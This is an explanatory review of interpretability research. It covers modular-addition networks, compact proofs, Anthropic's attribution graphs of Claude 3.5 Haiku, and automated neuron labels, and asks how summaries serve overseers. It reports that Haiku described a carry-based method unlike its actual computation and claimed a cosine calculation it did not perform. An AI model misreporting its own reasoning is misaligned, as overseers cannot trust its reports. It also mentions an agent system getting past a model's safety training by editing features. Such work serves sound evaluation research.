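The extra factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when restricted to a single circle. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, while the clock network got 100 per cent.

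"It adds by rotating around a circle" describes the clock network more exactly, but circular embeddings and perfect accuracy would seem to support that summary for either network. An overseer deciding whether to approve a compressed version would need to know which kind of network it was, because removing circles from a pizza network would cause errors on a predictable set of sums.

Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the decisive test for the pizza. It takes the logit of the correct answer for every pair of numbers and divides its average spread among pairs with the same gap, a − b, by its spread over all pairs. In a pizza the gap largely determines the logit, so the result is low. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock. A second test, gradient symmetricity, compares the effect of nudging the first number's embedding with that of nudging the second's. The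 pizza averages the two embeddings and so treats both numbers alike. It scored 99.37 per cent, and the clock scored 33.36 per cent.

Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers.

### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the division into clocks and pizzas. They trained hundreds of networks and re-examined the original clock and pizza models. In both kinds of model, the inputs to the MLP neurons formed the flat disc expected of a pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally, and that neither of the two tests always separates the architectures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract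 Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proposed a single algorithm for both, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several others.

The two architectures still aren't interchangeable. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' statistics, average gradient symmetricity differs very strongly between them, although individual networks overlap. Whether the architectures count as using one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail the description has to preserve, and a one-line summary doesn't show this.

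In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an explanation without first writing the explanation down. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then compare the internal representations. The pair scores 1 if a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, and 0 if it is always more similar to its own variants.

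The calibration used 600 transformers built to implement six hand-written ways of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sort the list and two count duplicates. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorters and counters. On name completion, scores averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia model families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

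A summary checked on a small model might carry over to a larger one that passes this test. Sun and Toneva suggest this for Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. But to make the variants, someone must already know which parts are irrelevant to the task, so they still need to find a circuit.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Similarity tests and ablations do not settle how complete an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose the stricter standard that an explanation should make it easier to prove that the network works.

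One test case is a set of 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer, and they averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy across the 16.8 million possible inputs. The short explanation is that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. More exactly, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39 and the others are much smaller, 40 gets about 77 per cent of the attention.

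A compact proof uses such an explanation to calculate a percentage that the network's true accuracy cannot fall below. The calculation has three parts:

1. Split the network's computation into what the explanation covers and a remainder.
2. Set the remainder to whatever values would do the most damage to the right answer.
3. Count the inputs on which the right answer still wins.

Step 2 is an ablation with the worst possible replacement values, so a gap in the explanation lowers the result. Step 3 needs shortcuts, since otherwise it would take as long as running the network on every input. For example, Gross and colleagues show that they don't have to test every mixture of four numbers. If the network is right on all the related inputs that contain only the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number, it is also right on the mixture.

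| Proof | What it uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into attention, copying and a direct path | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | Also, that attention depends on a number's size and hardly on the last number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without one shortcut | As above | 2 million | 34.9% |

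(The operation counts are rounded to powers of two. "Cubic" means that the work grows with the cube of how many different numbers are allowed.)

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. Reducing the work by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The network's actual accuracy is the same throughout, so the 70.2 per cent measures how much of it can be proved from the explanation with that amount of work. The proof in the last row omits a shortcut based on the finding that some quantities barely vary. Using the shortcut doubles the guarantee for about the same amount of work.

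An explanation's worth therefore depends on both columns. Brute force gives the best guarantee without any understanding, and "at least 0 per cent" takes no work to prove. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by how tight the bound is and its simplicity by how short the proof is. A better explanation improves one without worsening the other as much. Gross and colleagues found some support for this in their own networks. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

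### What the one-line account left out

Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the MLP layer in modular addition, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for the pizza network. The layer has to turn half the total angle into the whole angle, and it can use only neurons that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. (This function is called ReLU.)

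Their answer is that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron has its own offset φ, and the offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle. A neuron's contribution is like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles approximates the area under the whole curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

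The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The formula requires each neuron's output offset to be twice its input offset, and this held almost exactly in the trained network (R² above 0.99).

Yip and colleagues then bounded the approximation's error without running the layer on every pair of numbers. For the network's four frequencies, the true error was between 3 and 5 per cent, while the guaranteed limit was between 48 and 70 per cent. Any limit below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures some of the layer's behaviour. The limit is loose because accounting for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel would have taken too much computation. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, so the explanation seems to apply often but not always.

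They also explained why the clock formula fits the network's outputs better overall than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the pizza mechanism is the main one. Most neurons carry a weaker second signal at twice their main frequency, which raises the right answer's score where the pizza mechanism is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles from this signal but judged that they played no significant role in the final predictions. Someone who used the label "pizza" to predict the network's outputs would therefore overestimate how weak they are in those cases.

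### Choosing between rival explanations

A proof can also distinguish between explanations that ordinary experiments do not refute. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. One earlier team had explained such networks as multiplying matrices that represent the rearrangements, and another as sorting the rearrangements into families, called cosets, and ruling some families out.

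Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation into a proof, but it could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any of the 100 networks they trained. A proof based on their own explanation, which combines features of both earlier ones, guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average and ran about three times faster than brute force. It guaranteed nearly 100 per cent for about half the networks and 0 per cent for the rest. Many of the networks at 0 per cent departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, and the average without them was 91.7 per cent.

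Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions behind the coset explanation on a network where that explanation could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. A tight bound is therefore much stronger support for an explanation than a successful intervention of this kind. A bound of 0 per cent is weaker evidence against an explanation, because translating an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and an unnecessarily pessimistic translation can also produce 0.

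To build their proof, Wu and colleagues had to label each neuron with its role. The summary "It adds by rotating around a circle" omits those labels, so nobody could derive a useful bound on the network's accuracy from it alone. The proof supports the detailed explanation, and an overseer who reads only the summary has to trust that the two match. The guarantee loses less when summarised, because "provably right on at least 95 per cent of all inputs" is short and includes its scope. For networks this small, though, anyone could find the exact accuracy by running every input, so for now the proofs are mainly useful for grading explanations.

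### Why larger models are harder

The main obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. Gross and colleagues simplified four of the network's matrices separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. Deep networks have many more places where errors could build up.

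A proof of accuracy also needs a definition of the right answer for every input it covers. Arithmetic provides this definition, but a description such as "refuses harmful requests" doesn't. Even for arithmetic, the published account of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers is based on tracing and interventions, which don't provide a comparable guarantee.

Most recent work seeks guarantees weaker than a proof about the whole model. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search automatically for circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or under a continuous range of patched values. The second guarantee addresses a weakness of the name-completion results, whose scores changed with the choice of patched value.

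Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to the stand-in networks from which researchers read features. It bounds how far a stand-in can differ from the original model's layer when synonyms replace words in the input. In GPT-2 the gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. Retraining the stand-in for one layer cut the guaranteed limit by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 after synonym swaps. GPT-2's own sensitivity to synonyms may partly explain this, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21 per cent of the time. The method works on one layer at a time because current verifiers cannot handle the full model.

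Another option, which Gross and colleagues suggested, is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also funded the work on finding the maximum, did this for networks made only of MLP layers in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Its method calculates the average output from the weights, more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. So far the method covers untrained networks, which have no learned mechanism to explain.

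## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and their public summaries

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for approximately tracing how a language model reaches an answer, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the case studies. Anthropic also wrote a post for the public, and the business magazine Fortune covered the work the same day. Readers can compare these longer and shorter accounts of the same findings to see where each detail is left out.

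The method produces attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of features and their estimated causal influence on one output for one prompt.

### How researchers make a graph

The procedure has six steps:

1. **Train a stand-in.** A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers from 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Haiku with this network in place of its MLP layers is the replacement model.
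2. **Correct it for one prompt.** The researchers run Haiku on the prompt, measure how far the stand-in's output is from the real one, and add the difference back as error terms. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each earlier token) and hold them fixed.
3. **Calculate the edges.** With attention fixed, the influence of feature A on a later feature B is the activation of A times the weight of the connection between them. The input to B is the sum of all such influences, including those from error terms.
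4. **Prune.** An algorithm deletes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
5. **Group and label.** A researcher reads sample texts on which each feature is active, labels it, and merges related features. For example, several features for different Texas-related topics become one box called "Texas".
6. **Describe.** The researcher picks out the most interesting boxes, draws a simplified diagram and writes an account of it.

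After step 2, the corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses. They test these on the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group of features and checking whether later features and the answer change as predicted.

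In a broader check, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably accurate a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. The tests hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't detect effects that work by changing what the model attends to.

### What each step discards

Ameisen and colleagues give figures for some of the losses. Several come from a small research model with 18 layers and not from Haiku.

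| Step | What it discards | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | Whatever the features fail to reproduce | 21.7% reconstruction error for Haiku, 11.5% for the 18-layer model |
| Error terms | What the missing part represents | In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output ran from the prompt through readable features |
| Fixed attention | Why the model attended to one word and not another | None |
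| Pruning | Weaker nodes and edges | About 10 times fewer nodes, for a 20% loss in what the graph explains |
| Grouping | Differences between the features in a box | None |
| Description | Parts that are necessary but uninteresting | None, deliberately |

These figures measure different things, so they don't combine into a total. A harsher test is to run the replacement model without corrections. For the 18-layer model, it then chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. (These were fairly hard prompts, on which the original was right but less than 80 per cent confident.)

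Nobody has measured the last two steps, which are the closest to the overseer. Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. They reasonably chose not to measure the sufficiency of the simplified diagrams, because these omit dull but essential parts, such as features that register that a prompt is about maths. Labelling can also go wrong. Working from sample texts alone, the researchers thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed only because they could check arithmetic features on every sum, which they can't do for features about refusal.

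Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew the published cases from these successes. The method tends to fail on prompts longer than about 100 tokens, on obscure names, and on questions about why a model did not do something.

It also fails when the important computation happens in attention. Asked to pick the year in which the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku correctly answered "B". The graph traced this to features that are active just after "(B)" in the prompt, which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since narrowed this gap with a way to explain attention patterns and add them to the graphs.

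### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", its graph has three main paths from the two numbers to the answer. In one path, features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the size of the sum, one roughly and one a little more precisely. For instance, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths lead to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

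Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting features to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, which supports the claim that size and last digit have separate paths. The 8 is also the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should produce 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such patterns.

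The evidence for some individual features comes from more than one sum. Ameisen and colleagues mapped their activity across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in unrelated text, including an academic citation in which the model had to predict a year from a journal's volume number. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

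When asked how it got 95, Haiku described a different method. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's public post, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. An overseer who asked the model for a summary would have received a plausible sentence that bore little resemblance to how the model computed the answer. There is direct evidence for the parallel paths, but the evidence that Haiku does not also carry the 1 is weaker, because it relies on carrying being absent from a graph that omits part of the computation.

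*Circuit Tracing* describes three paths, two of which estimate the sum. The text of the companion paper combines these two estimates and so describes only two paths, as does the public post. The researchers had therefore already simplified the account before anyone wrote for the public. A typical one-sentence version would be "Claude estimates the sum and works out the last digit in parallel." This omits the suppression results and the unexplained part, but keeps the structure that the tests support. Merging the two estimates seems unlikely to affect any decision.

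### Planning a rhyme

The rhyme example starts with a request for a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". If Haiku always picks the most probable next token, its second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then choose a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, as if the model were writing towards a comparison.

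The researchers then changed these features at the line break and sampled 500 complete second lines for each change. Lindsey and colleagues report the most common final words:

| Final word | No change | "Rabbit" suppressed | "Rabbit" and "habit" suppressed, "green" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 22% | 2% | Not among the most common |
| habit | 34% | 26% | Not among the most common |
| it | 34% | 44% | Not among the most common |
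| green | Not among the most common | Not among the most common | 73% |

The features clearly affect which word ends the line. Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminates it as an ending, and adding "green" makes "green" the most common ending, although it doesn't rhyme. But the 500 lines generated without these changes all began from the same internal state at the line break, and 44 per cent of them ended in neither "rabbit" nor "habit". The candidates in the graph make some endings more likely but don't determine which one the model will use.

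Over complete sampled lines, suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" less common and "it" more common. This also complicates the best-known demonstration, in which Haiku continues from "His hunger was" and suppressing "rabbit" changes the rest of the line to "a powerful habit", which looks like a switch to a second plan.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Haiku had not planned or the stand-in had no feature for the planned word. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, though one of the successes they print ends in "hare". The 70 per cent measures how often researchers can impose an ending from the line break, not how often Haiku plans one.

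### The same couplet on Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to this couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a larger and newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They made the edit with a natural language autoencoder instead of an attribution graph. The autoencoder turns an activation into a text description and can turn a description back into an activation.

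The description at the line break mentioned rabbits repeatedly, which suggested that Opus 4.6 also planned the rhyme in advance. The researchers then edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activation at the line break. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

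Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the failures. The plan may matter most at a different layer from the one they edited, it may be spread over several tokens, or the tool may have reconstructed it imperfectly. Any of these would make the edit fail even if the model always planned, so the result doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 plans half of its rhymes. Nor is it comparable with the 70 per cent for Haiku, which came from a different method used on 25 poems.

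The evidence from this couplet supports only a limited reading of "the model plans its rhymes". There is evidence that both models represent possible rhymes before they start the second line, and that changing this representation often changes the rhyme. It doesn't show that the representation fixes the ending, or that the same thing happens in most poems. These limits don't matter to someone who wants to know whether a language model can prepare for a word several tokens ahead, but they do matter to someone who hopes to control a model by finding and editing its plans, because on this evidence the edit would fail about half the time.

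### Paper, post and press

Kahn (2025) reported the Haiku work for Fortune in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*. The table compares his article with the two papers and the public post. It includes another case study, in which Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

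| Detail | The two papers | Anthropic's post | Kahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of rhyme planning | Planned words found in about half of the poems; claims apply only to specific examples | "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" | What Claude does when someone asks for a poem |
| Effect size for rhymes | Injected word ended the line in 70% of cases | Two successful edits of one couplet | None |
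| Addition | Parallel paths, with suppression results of 98 and 91 | Two parallel paths, no test results | Not covered |
| Dallas | Two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut | Two steps "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" | Not covered |
| Share of prompts with a satisfying account | About a quarter | None | None |
| Unexplained part | Error terms, attention and inactive features, with examples of failure | Captures "only a fraction" of the computation, with possible artefacts | An approximation that may miss important neurons and doesn't capture attention |

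The post omits the effect sizes reported in the papers, so its readers learn that the edits worked but not how often.

Scope is lost more gradually. In the list of findings that opens the post, Anthropic writes that Claude "sometimes" uses concepts shared between languages and "on occasion" invents an argument to please the user. The sentence about planning has no such qualifier, although the researchers saw planned words in only half of the poems. Kahn goes further and introduces the results as answers about how Claude, "and probably most other LLMs", work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* covers one model, apart from a few comparisons with a smaller one, and explicitly declines to make broader claims.

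In the Dallas example, the researchers found that Haiku used an intermediate "Texas" step and a memorised shortcut at the same time. The intermediate step matters, because replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones made Haiku answer "Sacramento". But the words "rather than" in the post rule out the shortcut. An overseer could conclude from the post that the model doesn't use memorised associations in such cases, which would contradict the analysis and is unproven for the model.

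The summaries are best at conveying that part of the model's computation remains unexplained, though only in general terms. Kahn explains that the method doesn't capture attention, a limitation Anthropic's post never mentions. But his caveats come at the end, after a quotation predicting that researchers will soon know more about how models think than about how people do. Neither he nor the post gives the estimate of a quarter, which is probably the most useful number for someone deciding how far to rely on the method.

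Kahn's article also reverses one of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic had asked Haiku for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. Haiku's response included a claim that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Kahn reports this finding as if it came from "an easier question" that the model can answer almost instantly. Anthropic's easier question was about a square root, and on that one the model's written reasoning matched its internal steps. A reader of the article would therefore distrust the model's written reasoning on easy problems instead of hard ones.

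Other accounts omit the limits of the findings from their most prominent parts. The education company DeepLearning.AI headlined its report *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, though the text refers to one model and "selected prompts". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses a graph of Haiku answering a medical question to show which of two routes the model took. The main text states this conclusion without qualification, and the caveat that the graph is only approximate appears in a footnote. The conclusion has some independent support, since an intervention changed the model's answer, but anyone who repeats the conclusion from the main text will probably omit the caveat.

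The same pattern appeared in work on Opus 4.6. A caption in Anthropic's public post on that work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that the model plans to end its rhyme with "rabbit". The post warns that the tool's explanations can be wrong, but it doesn't mention that the edit worked only about half the time.

### The researchers' defence of simple accounts

Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined". They justify this by arguing that a faithful description of even a simple response seems to need a causal graph too large for anyone to take in. Interpretability is useful only if people can understand and trust its results, so someone has to reduce the graph to a readable size. The researchers also published interactive versions of their graphs, which let readers examine detail that the diagrams leave out.

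The researchers also argue that the cases are existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. One good example is enough to support such a claim, even if much remains unexplained. If changing the "rabbit" features changes the rhyme, then those features affect the rhyme, whatever else affects it. For the same reason, the researchers think the success of individual investigations is a better test of the method than any overall score, much as people judge a microscope by what it lets them discover.

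This is a good defence of the papers, whose readers know what kind of claim is being made. It works less well for a summary sentence that an overseer sees without the paper. "Claude plans ahead" reads as a general statement, with no sign that it began as an existence proof. The interactive graphs are little help to someone without training, since Lindsey and colleagues report that a single graph can take one of their own researchers more than an hour to understand.

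Overseers also often need to know that something is absent, such as a hidden goal, and existence proofs can't establish that. Lindsey and colleagues think that their method would very probably miss important safety-relevant computation, and that using it and finding no problem should reduce concern about a model only slightly.

### Asking a graph questions

Reading graphs takes so long that several groups have tried to automate it. Anthropic helped by releasing code for open-weight models two months after the papers. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), is more careful than the earlier post, describing the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping and labelling of features. A language model writes four or five variants of the original prompt with the same structure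 but different content, such as a different city, to test what the features respond to. *ADAG* (2026) covers the whole process, from tracing to written descriptions of each group, on questions about state capitals.

Both tools produce labels that a person still has to interpret. Circuit Oracle (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) is meant to answer the overseer's question directly. It uses several AI agents that take a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and follow the graph from node to node to find an answer. The agents need no extra training. For each type of task, they receive written instructions and suitable tools, including one that strengthens or suppresses features in the model under study.

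Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks:

- finding spurious features in the circuits of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations;
- extracting hidden knowledge from models fine-tuned to treat it as taboo;
- getting past a model's safety training by changing its features.

On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or beat methods that were designed for the task and did not use the graph. This suggests that general-purpose agents can get useful information from attribution graphs without hours of expert work. Where Circuit Oracle only matched the other methods, though, the graph may have been more a convenience than a source of new information.

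The tasks are well chosen in one respect, because researchers can check their outcomes without relying on the graph. If changing certain features makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, those features affect the model's behaviour, so success on such a task is evidence of fidelity to the model. Many of an overseer's questions can't be checked this way. If an overseer asks why a model refused a request, and the cause lies in the error terms, an agent can follow every edge correctly and still give the wrong reason.

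## One-line labels for neurons, features and attention heads

People usually write a sentence about a circuit from labels, the short descriptions already given to the circuit's parts, rather than straight from the measurements. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes, for instance, depends on "rabbit" being the right label for a group of features. If a label is wrong, every sentence that uses it contains the error, and checking the sentence against the labelled diagram won't reveal it, because the diagram uses the same label. The chance of an error also rises with the number of labels. If a sentence relies on four labels, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 41 per cent.

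A label can describe the inputs on which a part is active, or the effect that the part has on the output. Most published labels for neurons and features describe only the inputs, because their writers worked from texts on which the part was active. Readers may not notice the difference. Someone who hears of a "refusal neuron" will probably assume that switching it off makes the model refuse less, even if the label's author never tried. (Natural language autoencoders describe the network's state on one input, so their output isn't a label in this sense.)

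### Scoring a label by simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 label the 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. Nobody could check so many labels by hand, so they graded them by simulation:

1. Collect passages on which the neuron is most active, and record its activation at each token.
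2. Show GPT-4 these passages and activations, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and a set of passages, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the label's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation. Few labels scored even 0.8. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts 1,000 neurons at or above that level. Another count is 1,700, which is still less than 0.6 per cent of the total.

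Simulation was still the most widespread automatic test of labels when Feldhus and Kopf wrote their survey. They object that the simulator is an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label.

The choice of passages causes a more basic problem. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, and only a passage containing "2001" would reveal this. The five strongest passages all contain "2000". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

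1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5 per cent

So this label would almost always get a perfect score.

### Two harder tests

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. They first checked whether each neuron was active on everything its label covered and on nothing else. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered, and the researchers put these into sentences and recorded whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

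On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of what its label covered, and 50 per cent of what activated it fell outside the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The labels did contain information, since labels paired with random neurons scored zero. The standard was also strict, because it counted a neuron as active at any activation above zero. But the simulation score did not predict which of these 300 labels were better. Its correlation with the new results was −0.1, although the narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, would have weakened any correlation.

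The second test used activation patching. In Huang and colleagues' example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron labelled "years" represents the year and the model uses that information, replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

The experiments used tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. For each task, the researchers swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons in a layer. They did this in three orders, starting with the neurons with the highest-scoring relevant labels, starting with the neurons whose activity best tracked the relevant words, and choosing neurons at random. On most tasks, choosing by label worked about as well as choosing at random. Labels about numbers did better than random, but on every task, choosing by activity worked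 much better than choosing by label. The layers therefore contained neurons with a causal effect, but the labels were a poor guide to finding them.

Huang and colleagues never found a neuron that could change the answer alone. This is weaker evidence against the labels, because a neuron could do exactly what its label describes and still be outweighed by hundreds of others. But it does count against the common practice of using labels to choose a single part to switch off.

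Some of the labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of the labels that Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not cover pasta, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium than English. That would remove the ambiguity, but many overseers couldn't read the labels.

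### Rebuilding a layer from its labels

A set of labels can also be tested all at once, by removing part of a network and rebuilding it from the labels alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, did this at EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models:

1. They trained a stand-in for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The stand-in had 32,768 features, and 32 of them were active on any given token.
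2. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature.
3. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, read a label and a passage and predicted from 0 to 10 how active the feature would be on the last token. It did this for every feature.
4. The researchers rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often, and as strongly, as it really was. They kept the 32 highest.
5. They ran Pythia with this reconstruction in place of the layer's real output, and measured how well it predicted the next token.

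Predicting the activations from their labels for 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions. Paulo and Belrose describe the damage by comparing the altered model with earlier versions of Pythia, saved during training. Using the stand-in with its real activations already reduced Pythia to the level of a version trained on 25 per cent of the data. When every activation was predicted from a label, Pythia fell to the level of a version trained on 10 to 15 per cent. Using all 32,768 labels was therefore little better than setting the layer's output to zero.

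The labels failed mainly because they were too broad. Even if the simulator correctly recognised inactive features 99 per cent of the time, it would wrongly mark about 330 of them as active on each token, ten times the number of features that are active. Its actual rate was around 80 per cent, which means about 6,500 such errors per token. Rescaling removed many of these errors, but also many of the correct predictions.

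Llama 3 8B is a small model, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same labels. Still, labels that scored well on a separate test also led to more accurate predictions here, which suggests that the wording mattered. Most labels are based on texts where the feature is active, so their writers see few of the cases that a label should exclude. Every feature in this experiment had a label, but the labels together couldn't reproduce what the layer does. An overseer could easily mistake a diagram with a readable label on every box for a full explanation of the layer.

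### Better labels, and labels for outputs

The results from 2023 and January 2025 no longer fairly measure what labels can do. One improvement is to describe a part's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) presents two methods for this. VocabProj lists the tokens that a feature promotes most directly, while TokenChange strengthens the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely. Labels based on these lists were especially useful for steering a model, and combining them with input-based labels gave better descriptions than input-based labels alone. But both methods can describe only what individual tokens can express, and the test of how well labels predict effects was noisy.

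*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of what an input-based label can miss. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label, which describes when it is active, doesn't include "John", so an overseer who searched the labels for the source of that name would miss this neuron.

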